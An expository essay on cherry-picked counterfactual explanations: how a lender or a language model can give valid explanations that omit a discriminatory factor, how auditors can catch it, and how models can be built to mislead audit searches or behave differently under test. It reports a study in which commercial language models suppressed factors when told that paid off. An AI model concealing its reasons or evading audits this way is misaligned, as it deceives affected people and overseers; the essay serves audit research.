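# Valid but cherry-picked counterfactual explanations from a model that hides its reasons

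## What a counterfactual explanation shows and what it can leave out

A counterfactual explanation states a change to a model's input that would have changed the model's decision. For instance, a bank that turns down a loan application might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies give such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained a right to an explanation. A neural network can have millions of interacting variables, which nobody can usefully describe to a loan applicant. Part of the proposal's appeal was that applicants wouldn't have to understand these variables and banks wouldn't have to publish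 them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) defines counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities: if this had happened, that would have followed. On the account that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1973, such a conditional is true, roughly, when the closest possible world in which the "if" part holds is also a world in which the "then" part holds. Anyone with access to a model can come very close to observing that world by changing the income, running the model again and looking at the decision. Counterfactual claims about history can't be tested this way.

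That check covers only the change somebody chose to mention. If a different gender would also have changed the decision, the bank can leave that out without telling the applicant anything false. A language model explaining its own answers could do the same. The question is whether a model that hides a reason this way would pass an audit.

### Four ways to reverse one refusal

Suppose a lender adds up an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, five points for each year in the current job, and ten points if the applicant is male. It approves anyone who reaches 60:

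score = income + 5 × years employed + 10 if male; approve if score ≥ 60

A woman with an income of 40 and two years in her job scores 50, and the lender refuses her. Her score would be 60 if her income were 50, if she had four years in her job, or if she were a man with the same record. With an income of 80 and ten years in her job, she would score 130. Each of these four edits produces a flip, meaning a change of decision caused by an edit to the input. All four are therefore true counterfactual explanations, but only the change of sex reveals that the rule favours men.

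A counterfactual explanation is valid if the model changes its decision when it is run again on the edited input. For language models, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) requires the second run to take place in a new context window, because seeing the original prediction could bias the new one.

All four edits pass that test, but they are not equally small. A valid counterfactual is minimal when no smaller edit, by a stated measure of distance, changes the decision. The jump to 80 and ten years is not minimal, since the applicant would have got the loan with far less. The ranking of the other three depends on the measure. They tie if we count the features changed, because each changes only one. Comparing the sizes of the changes requires a way to convert between dollars and years, which lenders usually derive from the spread of their own data.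 Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call the result somewhat arbitrary, because one lender might equate a year on the job with $5,000 of income and a competitor with $10,000.

If $5,000 of income counts as one year of employment, the income edit and the employment edit are equally far away. If $10,000 does, the income edit is half as far as the employment edit. Neither rate sets the distance between a woman and a man, so someone has to choose that number too. A lender that uses the $10,000 rate and sets the distance between the sexes at more than one year of employment will find that the income edit is the nearest one that flips the decision. Its explanation will then leave out gender, even though the lender followed its own rule exactly.

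### Why the choice is so wide

The toy rule has many more than four flips. An income of 45 with three years works, as does every other combination that reaches 60. A real model may have dozens of features, and different search methods find different flips.

Wachter and colleagues hold the model f fixed and look for the edited input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, y′ the desired output and d a distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises straying from the original. They increase λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their preferred d divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data, and adds up the results. This tends to leave most features alone. Because such a search can settle on a merely local optimum, they start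 it from several random points, and the various end points can serve as a set of alternative explanations.

They tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, searching for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With plain squared distance, the search returned a white student with a grade average of 5.3, well outside the expected range, and an exam score of 28.9. With the weighted distance, the search on the same student and network returned a white student with a grade average still at 3.3 and an exam score of 33.5.

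Switching the search method matters at least as much. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that, on its biodegradation dataset, DiCE changed an average of 1.7 features, Growing Spheres 10.1, and the method of Wachter and colleagues 22.6. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares algorithms on a single refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the applicant's other investments, and another changed only the bank account entry. Of the eight counterfactuals listed, one changed the applicant's sex, but it also changed all thirteen other features, so nobody could tell from it whether sex had mattered.

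### When gender flips nothing by itself

Changing gender alone is enough to reverse the decision for the woman who scores 50. Another woman, with an income of 35 and two years of employment, scores 45. As a man she would score 55, and the lender would still refuse. A paired test, which runs the model on two inputs that differ in one attribute and compares the decisions, would therefore show no effect of gender in her case. But she needs an income of 50 to be approved, while a man with the same employment record needs only 40. Changing her gender would reverse the decision if her income also rose by 5.

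Under some common definitions of "minimal", she will never be told about the combination "male, and 5 more of income". Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, sort existing methods by what they minimise. Some minimise the set of features changed, so that no other flip uses only part of that set. Others minimise the number of features or the distance. A higher income alone can flip her decision, so both feature-based definitions exclude the combination. Under a distance measure, it can be the closest flip only if the step from woman to man counts for less than 10 of income.

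Amgoud and Cooper also separate sufficient reasons from necessary ones. A sufficient reason is a set of new values that would bring about a different decision. Nearly all existing methods return a weak form of it, which flips the decision for this applicant but may not do so for others. For example, an income of 50 flips the decision for a woman with two years of employment but not for a woman with one. A necessary reason is a set of present values such that any change to them, with the rest held fixed, would flip the decision. For the woman scoring 50, being female is the only necessary reason, since a change of income could be a cut, which would not reverse the refusal. The woman scoring 45 has no necessary reason. An auditor who asks whether her gender was necessary for the refusal would therefore be told no, even though the lender gives every man ten extra points.

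### What concealment takes

To hide a reason for its decision, a model needs some knowledge of which edits flip that decision, a motive to hide one of them, and control over which ones people see. A company that explains its model's decisions needs the same three things. Either can be the explanation provider, the party that chooses which counterfactual to show.

A company can run searches to find out which changes would flip its model's decision. A language model that answers without running any searches has to predict its own behaviour, and Mayne and colleagues found that models are poor at identifying the smallest change that would flip their decision. Rough knowledge may be enough, though. A model can guess that an applicant with twice the income and five times the years of employment would get the loan, even if it doesn't know where the threshold lies.

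The motives Goethals and colleagues list are escaping liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and making money. A model's "motive" may be only training or instructions that favour answers without the awkward reason. This kind of explanation gives the provider control with almost no extra effort. Barocas and colleagues observe that any explanation that highlights a few features must withhold others, and that whoever withholds them gains power over the recipient. A provider can also change the algorithm or its settings or, where the search involves chance, rerun it until it produces a convenient explanation.

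The hidden reason can be an identity cue rather than a field labelled "gender". An identity cue is a part of the input that signals gender, ethnicity, religion or a similar trait, such as the first name on a CV. The model would then hide the counterfactual in which the same CV has another name. The hidden reason can also be sycophancy, which means answering to agree with or please the user or grader, regardless of the evidence. Suppose a user mentions that she finds a study convincing and asks a language model to assess it, and the model praises the study because of her remark. The explanation "With a much smaller sample, I would have rated it lower" may be valid, but it doesn't mention her remark.

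Of the other failures that can look similar, a false explanation is the easiest to detect. If the lender tells the woman scoring 50 that an income of 45 would have been enough, running the model once with that income shows that she would have scored 55 and still been refused.

An honest explanation can also be poor. The suggestion of 80 and ten years might come from a clumsy search. "Earn 50" is true of the model, but a woman who follows it by moving to a better-paid job starts again at zero years, scores 50 and is refused again. Barocas and colleagues describe this problem. Many methods also leave out gender on purpose because nobody can act on it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, warns that advice about what to change can therefore mask bias when gender or race made the biggest difference to the decision, and wants providers to make clear that such advice does not explain the decision. Goethals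 and colleagues distinguish these unintended flaws from deliberate selection, where the provider knows of a better explanation for the recipient and withholds it. The explanation may be worded identically in both cases, so Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking without reference to intent, as showing a valid counterfactual although another ranks higher under the agreed criterion.

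A model that behaves differently under test is a separate problem. If the lender's system could recognise an audit and drop the ten points while it lasted, the auditor's own run with "male" would give a misleading result. A concealing model of the kind described here gives its real decision on every run, but nobody has yet run the input that would reveal the ten points.

### Why checking validity does not find the omission

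Proponents of counterfactual explanations like to point out, Sullivan notes, that these cannot be false because they come from the model itself. For valid ones that is correct. It does nothing about omission, as a comparison with a second lender makes plain. This competitor uses the same rule without the ten points for men. Here are the scores of the woman with an income of 40 and two years of employment under both rules:

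| Input | Lender's rule | Competitor's rule without gender |
|---|---|---|
| As she applied | 50, refuse | 50, refuse |
| Income 50 | 60, approve | 60, approve |
| Four years employed | 60, approve | 60, approve |
| Income 80 and ten years | 130, approve | 130, approve |
| Male | 60, approve | 50, refuse |

The two rules give the same decision for every woman, whatever her income and employment. An auditor could confirm a thousand counterfactuals about income and employment, for a thousand different women, and still have no evidence that favours one rule over the other. Because each check tests only what the lender said, the results cannot reveal what it left out.

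If the explanations were minimal, comparing those given to men with those given to women could expose the lender, because a man needs 50 points from income and employment and a woman needs 60. Edits larger than necessary, such as "income 80 and ten years", would hide that difference too, which is one reason for an auditor to care about minimality as well as validity.

Wachter and colleagues wrote that a nearest counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law-school results, for example, the search with the weighted distance changed the race of both Black students. For a white student with an exam score of 18.3, it changed only the score, to 34.9, although the same network had made all the predictions. Hinns and colleagues conclude that reproducing a reported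 explanation in an audit does not rule out selective disclosure.

So the auditor has to try edits that the provider never mentioned, and even the obvious edit, changing gender, may not flip the decision. Under the lender's rule, changing gender alone flips it only for women who score at least 50 and less than 60, and for men who score at least 60 and less than 70. For a woman who scores below 50, the auditor has to change gender and something else together.

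## The lender that withholds the gender counterfactual

If the lender has told an auditor how it chooses among valid counterfactuals, she can check whether it followed its own rule before she tries any edits of her own. In a fictional example from Hinns and colleagues, Bob's loan model refuses Alice, and Bob says he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. He tells Alice that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan. But changing only her gender, one feature instead of two, would also have reversed the refusal. Bob broke his stated rule because he didn't want Alice to know that the decision depended on gender.

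### When an explanation counts as cherry-picked

Hinns and colleagues start from everything the provider could have reported. Let F be a set of models and M a set of search methods. The admissible explanations for an applicant x are whatever those methods return on those models:

E(x) = {m(f, x) : f in F, m in M}

A utility function u scores each of them. A strict ranking then puts them in order of score, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that exactly one explanation has rank 1. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

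rank(e) > 1

Because many searches involve chance, Hinns and colleagues treat each random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, as a separate method. They call the combination of models, methods and ranking the explanation specification.

Under this strict standard, a provider that runs one ordinary search and reports the result in good faith has still cherry-picked if another admissible seed would have found a better explanation. Yet a lender passes if its only method never edits gender, because the gender counterfactual is then not admissible. Such a method is easy to set up. Goethals and colleagues point out that the search tool DiCE takes a list of the features it may change, and that if the provider removes sensitive features from this list, the explanations will never reveal discrimination. Hinns and colleagues assume a sound specification, fixed independently of the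 results, and set aside whether it is fair. A lender that openly leaves gender out of its search could therefore conceal the ten points it gives men without cherry-picking.

### Choosing the criterion after seeing the candidates

Suppose that edits to gender are admissible. Hinns and colleagues list five valid counterfactuals for a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom the model has refused a loan:

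| Candidate | Income (€) | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Scaled distance | Rank by scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | – | – | – | – |
| e1 | 28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | 30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | 26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
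| e4 | 35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | 30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Counting changed features puts e1 first, since it changes only her income and her gender. Three candidates tie at three changes, and the lower number wins a tie. A lender that wants to keep gender out of sight has to report e2 or e3, and under this criterion either one is cherry-picked. (Hinns and colleagues at one point name e4 as the provider's choice, but e4 changes her gender too.)

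The lender can escape by announcing a different criterion. It scales income and age so that the lowest value in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, counts a switch of gender or of employment type as 1, and measures the straight-line distance from the applicant to each candidate. Now e3 comes first:

distance to e1 = √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.044

distance to e3 = √(1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

The switch from woman to man adds 1 to the distance to e1, and the switch from a temporary to a permanent job adds 1 to the distance to e3. Since these are equal, the small changes in income and age determine which is closer.

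The margin is so small that other reasonable choices erase or reverse it. If the lender added up the changes without squaring them, which is just as common, e1 and e3 would tie at 1.3. The scaling also depends on the highest income in the table, which is e4's. If that income were €40,000 instead of €35,000, e1 would come first, at 1.020 against 1.022, even though nobody proposes to report e4. A lender that tries a few such variants before announcing one can often find one that suits it.

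Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, meaning that the provider leaves out the criterion it really used and discloses another that makes its choice look optimal. An auditor who sees only this case has little to object to, because straight-line distance is a standard measure. The provider can also reasonably defend using it here, since counting features leaves three of the five candidates tied.

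### Audits of a provider that avoids sex

When an auditor looks at more applicants, the provider has to justify every explanation by the same criterion. Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and ran the random version of DiCE with ten seeds, so each person had ten candidate explanations. The provider in the experiment avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to follow an ordinary criterion. The auditor had the code, the model and the seeds, so she could rank all ten candidates herself.

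When the provider claimed to choose by straight-line distance, ten people were enough to catch it. Some of the explanations it reported were not the closest of the ten candidates. (The formula that Hinns and colleagues print for the provider's hidden criterion gives sensitive changes a score of 100,000, which would favour them. A minus sign seems to be missing.)

When the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first ten cases. She extended the check to 100 people, and for eight of them the reported explanation changed more features than the best candidate did. Two candidates rarely have exactly the same distance, but many change the same number of features. Whenever an explanation that leaves sex unchanged ties with the best one, the provider can report it without scoring any worse. And if only eight cases in 100 show a discrepancy, a sample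 of ten can easily contain none.

The provider did this well partly because the auditor compared only scores, which left the provider free to choose among tied explanations. The definition calls for a fixed tie-breaking rule. If the provider had committed to one, such as "lowest seed first", the auditor could have checked whether each reported explanation was the one the rule selects.

An auditor may also not know which seeds the provider used, which lets the provider pass off cherry-picked counterfactuals as the result of ordinary randomness. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* notes that different random seeds can generate different sets of counterfactuals. The random method replaces one feature with a value taken from someone else in the training data, then two features, then three, and stops as soon as the decision flips, so the number of features it changes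 depends largely on chance.

To measure how much this matters, Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and the search seed 50 times, and ran each variant once with all features open to change and once with the sensitive ones locked. This gave 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, even though it had fewer options. Locking features can help a search that stops early, because it steers the search away from pointless changes. Distance and plausibility (how closely a counterfactual resembles real cases) varied with the seeds in a similar way. The search seed made more difference than the model seed, and switching between DiCE's search methods made more difference than changing seeds within the random method.

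An auditor can't tell from one average score whether the provider locked the sensitive features. The restriction does show over many runs, since the restricted search came out no better in the other 75 pairs. A simpler check, which these quality scores leave out, is to count how many of 500 explanations change sex, relationship or marital status. None will if they come from the restricted search. In the audit of 100 people, the best explanation under the stated criterion must have changed one of those features in at least eight cases, so 500 explanations without a single such change would be hard to explain by chance. The provider's best reply would be that it locks those features openly because nobody can act on them, and an auditor couldn't use the count to refute that.

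### What the auditor can establish with more or less access

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the explanation process:

| Access | What the auditor has | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural | The stated models, methods and criterion, with code and seeds | Whether the reported explanation ranks first under the stated procedure |
| Partial procedural | Some of these, such as code without seeds, or predictions without the model | Whether the stated procedure could have produced the explanation |
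| Explanation-only | The explanations, perhaps pooled by several applicants or by journalists | Very little about the alternatives |

Even full access leaves a gap, because a provider could run 1,000 seeds and disclose only the ten that suit it.

The same gap exists one step earlier, when a company chooses the model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who train many models of nearly equal accuracy and keep the one whose decision on a particular person suits them. On four datasets about credit, income and reoffending, this kind of selection could reverse the decision for a large share of people. An auditor with the training data and code could reproduce the chosen model but would learn nothing about those the developer discarded. By the paper's analysis, only a search plan registered in advance would expose the selection. The paper covers decisions,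 not explanations, but a company that can pick its model this way also controls the set F from which its explanations come.

Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable at the explanation-only level if nothing restricts the models, the methods or the utility. If every conceivable model and method is admissible, then for any counterfactual, some model and method together return it, so the admissible set contains every counterfactual. To clear a reported explanation, the auditor would have to rule out a better one anywhere in that set, and in general no finite procedure can do this.

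"Undetectable" is a strong word for a result about the difficulty of clearing a provider of cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues themselves remark that a single admissible explanation with a higher utility is enough to expose it. They also assume a set that contains every conceivable counterfactual, which is so broad that the definition of cherry-picking loses its point. Only one counterfactual in that set has rank 1, so practically every provider has cherry-picked, including the honest ones. If each feature has only finitely many possible values, the set is finite but usually enormous, and the difficulty becomes the amount of computation needed.

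An auditor who can run the lender's model is in a much better position than the proposition assumes, because F then has only one member. Suppose the lender reports e3 and claims to prefer few changes. Since e3 changes three features, any better explanation changes one or two. An auditor interested in gender only has to try changing gender alone and gender together with one other feature. If she set gender to male and raised the income in steps of €1,000, she would reach e1 by the third step.

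The lender could reply that its search never found e1, which would make e1 inadmissible and the choice of e3 innocent. That may answer the charge of cherry-picking, but the auditor can run the model again on a woman with the same €28,000, job and age. If the model refuses her, it has given different decisions to two people who differ only in gender, whatever the lender's search found.

Hinns and colleagues also prove that an auditor can sometimes catch a provider that falsely claims its model belongs to a simple family, because the explanations may imply a decision rule too complex for that family. A lender might claim to use a linear scorecard, which adds up points for gender and income, and yet tell one refused applicant that she needed more than €50,000 and another that he needed less. In a linear scorecard, extra income can't help one applicant and hurt the other, so the claim must be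 false. This check exposes a lie about the model but not a selective choice among true explanations. The lender that gives men ten extra points does use a linear scorecard, and everything it tells applicants about income and employment is consistent with one.

### How easily a provider can avoid a feature

A lender can hide gender this way only if it has a valid counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) ran ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each and 200 cases per dataset. For each case, they calculated the share of features that at least one method left unchanged. The average was 99.6% for both kinds of model, and on the Adult data it was 100%. A provider free to switch methods could therefore keep nearly any single feature out of nearly any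 explanation. Getting a particular feature in would be harder, since on average only about 62% of features appeared in at least one of the explanations.

The 99.6% figure needs careful interpretation. Short explanations leave out most features anyway. For example, one that changes two of 14 features leaves out 86% of them. The measure also applies to one feature at a time, so if one method avoids sex and another avoids marital status, both features count as avoidable even if no method avoids both. And the average covers all features, including many that had little to do with the decision. A feature that dominates a decision may be much harder to avoid.

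One of their cases from the Adult data is a 26-year-old widow in local government whose income the model predicts is below $50,000. Nine of the ten methods found a counterfactual for her, and six of the nine changed her race or sex. The other three changed neither, and two of those changed only her capital gain, to 8,614. A provider could report this counterfactual without cherry-picking, because no counterfactual can change fewer than one feature. The six that changed her race or sex don't show that either mattered, because each also changed several other features.

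Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, draw a broader conclusion from this kind of ambiguity. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to somebody who may contest it. In an adversarial setting, they argue, the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and sometimes the comparison data, and defend each choice as reasonable, so it doesn't need to attack or tamper with the method. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may often help people more than the closest one alone, but with that many to choose from, a provider might give a long list that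 never mentions gender.

The choice of model also affects which counterfactuals are available. On the same credit data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person under a model built from decision trees, and fewer than half of them also worked under logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. On a breast cancer dataset, they found many counterfactuals that changed a single variable under a linear model and none under a random forest, although the two models had similar error rates. An examiner who reads the code may discover deliberate tampering, but would have trouble arguing that the provider should have used the other model.

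This rests on the philosophical claim that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. The claim is persuasive when the question is which explanation is right for a given person. But a provider can still have something to hide, because a test can settle whether changing the person's gender flips the decision.

Bordt and colleagues would agree, and they base their practical advice on it. They say that an examiner must be able to query the model even to check that the explanations have anything to do with it, and that once she can, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. That is sound advice for finding out whether the lender favours men, but it doesn't help applicants who have only their explanations. It also undervalues the leads that explanations can provide, such as a difference between the minimal explanations that men and women receive.

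### When the model explains its own decision

A language model that explains itself has no separate search tool and no stated specification. Under the definition, each wording of the question and each random draw would count as a separate method, but an auditor has no ranking to inspect, even if she has the model's weights. The model may have produced e3 without ever considering e1, because its training made answers without gender more likely. The answer would still be cherry-picked if another admissible answer ranked higher under a criterion that the auditor had set beforehand. If she sets none, the model can supply one afterwards, for instance that a permanent job is something the applicant can work towards. The model needs only a plausible sentence to do this, while a company has to find a distance measure that puts e3 first.

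Ordinary error can hide a model's cherry-picking better than random seeds can hide a company's. Language models are poor at finding the smallest changes that flip their own decisions, so even an honest one will often give an explanation with a rank above 1, and such a rank is weak evidence of concealment. But an auditor can ask a model the same question in hundreds of separate conversations and count how often it mentions gender. If it never mentions gender, even though changing the applicant's gender flips the decision, she has found a systematic omission. She still won't know whether the model concealed gender's effect or failed to detect it.

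Whether hiding a reason pays can depend on how the auditor spends her checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had language models give each part of an input an importance score between 0 and 1. These scores aren't counterfactual explanations, but the auditor checks them in the same way, by changing one part of the input and looking for a flip. Let Δ be the share of edits to a factor that flip the answer, and p the importance that the model reports. The auditor estimates Δ from n edits and deducts the squared difference between p and her estimate. On average, a checked factor costs the model

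(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The term Δ(1 − Δ)/n comes from sampling noise, so even a truthful model incurs this penalty. Suppose that edits to a person's identity flip the answer half of the time, and that the auditor makes three edits. The average penalty is then 0.083 for a truthful report of 0.5 and 0.333 for a report of 0. The truthful report therefore has the lower penalty if the auditor decides what to check without regard to the report. But an auditor with a small budget may well concentrate on the factors reported as important. A factor with a reported importance of 0 then goes unchecked and adds no penalty, so the model does better by hiding it.

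Zhang and colleagues described such payoffs to five commercial language models and had each make a single choice between reporting truthfully and suppressing the factors. The models switched almost deterministically between truth and suppression as the audit rule changed. This is evidence that they choose the option with the higher payoff when told the payoffs, but not that they hide factors unprompted. The method also edits one factor at a time, so it would miss a woman who would be approved only if her gender were changed and her income were slightly higher.

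The incentive to withhold a factor also comes from the noise. If edits to a factor always flip the answer, or never do, the noise term is zero and reporting the factor truthfully is penalized no more than leaving it out. The lender's ten points for men are such a case, because changing a given applicant's gender either always reverses the decision or never does. A model that applied this rule would need some other incentive to withhold it.

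## Classifiers built to mislead the auditor's own search

An auditor who runs her own counterfactual search doesn't depend on which valid counterfactuals the lender chooses to show. If her search always found the smallest change that would reverse a decision, she could also expose the lender by comparing the results for men and women. But most searches don't always find it, and a lender that knows which search she uses can build its model to exploit that weakness.

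Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built models of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. The counterfactuals the auditor finds are valid and, on average, require changes of about the same size for both groups. For the favoured group, however, much smaller changes would also have flipped the decision.

### How a search misses a cheaper change

These searches are hill-climbing methods. They usually start from the applicant's data, take whichever small step most improves their objective, and repeat until no small step helps. The result is the best point in its neighbourhood, but a better one may exist elsewhere.

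Suppose a model refuses a loan to a man with an income of 40. His score would dip slightly at an income of 41 and then climb steeply, and at 43 he would get the loan. A search that starts at 40 finds that a little more income lowers his score, so it increases his years of employment instead and ends up recommending eight more years of work. The same search started at 41 would have found the income of 43. Both answers are valid, but the auditor gets only the one that requires eight more years of work.

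The lender's simple points rule has no such dips, but a neural network can have many, and whoever trains it can influence where they are. Slack and colleagues trained networks so that the search gave similar results for both groups when it started from people's real data. When they added a small fixed shift to the favoured group's data before searching, the same search found much closer counterfactuals for that group. In their illustration, the shift changes a male applicant's age by half a year. A lender that knows the shift can apply it to men's data before searching and so offer them easier terms, while an auditor who doesn't know it sees equal treatment.

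### What the auditor would have seen

The experiments used two main datasets. Communities and Crime describes US communities by 99 numerical features, and the model predicts whether violent crime is high. The protected group was communities with a Black majority, and the desired outcome was a low-risk prediction. German Credit covers loan applicants. Women were the protected group, and the search could change seven numerical features.

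The four search methods were that of Wachter and colleagues, a variant that favours changing few features, a method guided by typical approved cases ("prototypes"), and DiCE. The cost of a counterfactual is its distance from the person's or community's real data, even when the search started from shifted data. These are the average costs on Communities and Crime:

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, search started after the shift | Reduction |
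|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× |
| Sparse variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× |

The twentyfold reduction is exceptional. On German Credit the reductions were by factors of 1.8 to 2.2, although some of the costs and gaps printed for that dataset are inconsistent. A further test with DiCE on the larger Adult dataset gave a factor of 2.1. Slack and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on Communities and Crime because 99 features leave more room for it than seven.

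With the method of Wachter and colleagues, an ordinary network trained on the same data gave average costs of 22.70 for majority-Black communities and 19.11 for the others, a gap of 3.59. The manipulated network cut the gap to 0.37 but made the changes appear more costly for everyone. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the manipulated network. Checking accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since manipulation lowered it by at most 3.3 percentage points on either dataset. A check for unrealistic suggestions wouldn't have helped much, because the low-cost counterfactuals resembled real low-risk communities more closely than the high-cost ones did.

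The tables don't report how large a change majority-Black communities would need after the same shift. If the shift would help them just as much, the network may not favour either group, and the discrimination would lie in the owner's decision to apply the shift to only one. So the experiment shows that the search can miss much smaller changes for the favoured group, but not that the other group lacks them.

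### Three defences

The first defence is to start the search from a different point. With the method of Wachter and colleagues on the Communities and Crime dataset, starting from the average favourably predicted case still left a 16.9-fold reduction. Starting from a random point left a 4.3-fold reduction, and adding random noise to the applicant's own data only a 1.2-fold one. Random starts were less reliable with the sparse variant, where the reduction rose from 2.3-fold to 7.4-fold.

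Slack and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a drawback of adding noise, because the manipulated network was then right only 75.3% of the time. But noise in an auditor's search doesn't alter the lender's model. The accuracy and the size of the shift differ for each starting rule, so the researchers seem to have trained a new manipulated network against each one. In that case, the lost accuracy is a drawback for the cheating lender. They also call noise the most effective choice throughout, yet on German Credit random starts left smaller reductions than noise for all three methods they compared. An auditor doesn't have to choose between them, because she can search from many points and keep the closest result, much as Wachter and colleagues originally proposed.

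The second defence is to let the search change fewer features. As Slack and colleagues removed features from the search at random, ten at a time, from 99 down to 59, they became unable to train a network that hid counterfactuals requiring only small changes, and accuracy hardly changed. An auditor interested in gender would have to keep gender in the search and drop other features, so she would miss any counterfactual that requires changing a dropped feature.

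A simpler model also leaves less room for traps. Using a quarter of the parameters made the cost reduction substantially smaller, but it also lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. An auditor can't impose this defence herself, so it depends on a regulator or a lender with nothing to hide.

Keeping the search method secret might also help, because the attack assumes the designer knows it. Slack and colleagues reply that public agencies often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They leave open whether a network built to mislead one search would also mislead another.

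### Searches that can rule out anything closer

Slack and colleagues also called for explanations with optimality guarantees, meaning proof that no closer counterfactual exists. Such methods describe the whole network as equations and constraints for a solver. The solver has to exclude every closer point, so it can't get stuck in a dip in the score. *CONFEX*, a 2025 paper on counterfactuals with statistical guarantees, notes that this approach returns the closest valid counterfactual whenever one exists, whereas gradient-based methods may return a worse one or none.

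Finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so no known method is fast in every case. In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran exact solvers with a time limit on 9,000 cases from four tabular datasets, and the solvers certified the closest counterfactual in 3,448 of them. Their faster method, which explores several regions at once, came within 1% of the certified optimum in 82.7% of those cases, but it does not certify its results. The cases that the solvers did not certify within the time limit are probably harder.

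Ordinary methods did badly on these networks even though nobody had built them to mislead a search. In 41.1% of cases, the best of the nine older heuristics came within 5% of the smallest distance that any heuristic found, compared with 94.6% for DASH. An auditor with a standard tool may therefore overstate how far an input must move to flip the decision, even when the lender is honest. A dishonest lender can also make exact search harder. The manipulated networks of Slack and colleagues used tanh units, whose smooth curves a solver has to approximate or handle with more difficult equations. An auditor who can only query the model can't write down the equations that exact search needs.

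Much of the recent work on "robust" counterfactuals addresses a different problem, whether a counterfactual still works after the lender updates its model. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods and two standard ones against eight kinds of update. On a breast cancer dataset, the counterfactuals from one method survived small changes to the network's parameters 94% of the time, but survived retraining from a new random start only 11% of the time. The method whose counterfactuals survived updates best always produced the most distant ones. Distant counterfactuals may suit an applicant who needs advice that will last, but they are little use to an auditor who wants to know how small a change would have changed the decision.

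Even if the auditor finds that small shifts in the input change the results for one group, she hasn't proved that anyone intended it. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites work in which, without any manipulation, minority groups received counterfactuals more sensitive to small changes in the input. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for audits that compare each person with similar people, because the verdict on the same model can depend on who counts as similar.

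### Hiding a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

The manipulated networks above give the auditor their real decisions on every input, but an older attack uses a model that behaves differently under test. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, run a model on many altered copies of an input to estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision. The altered copies often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone but applied a harmless rule to inputs that looked artificial.

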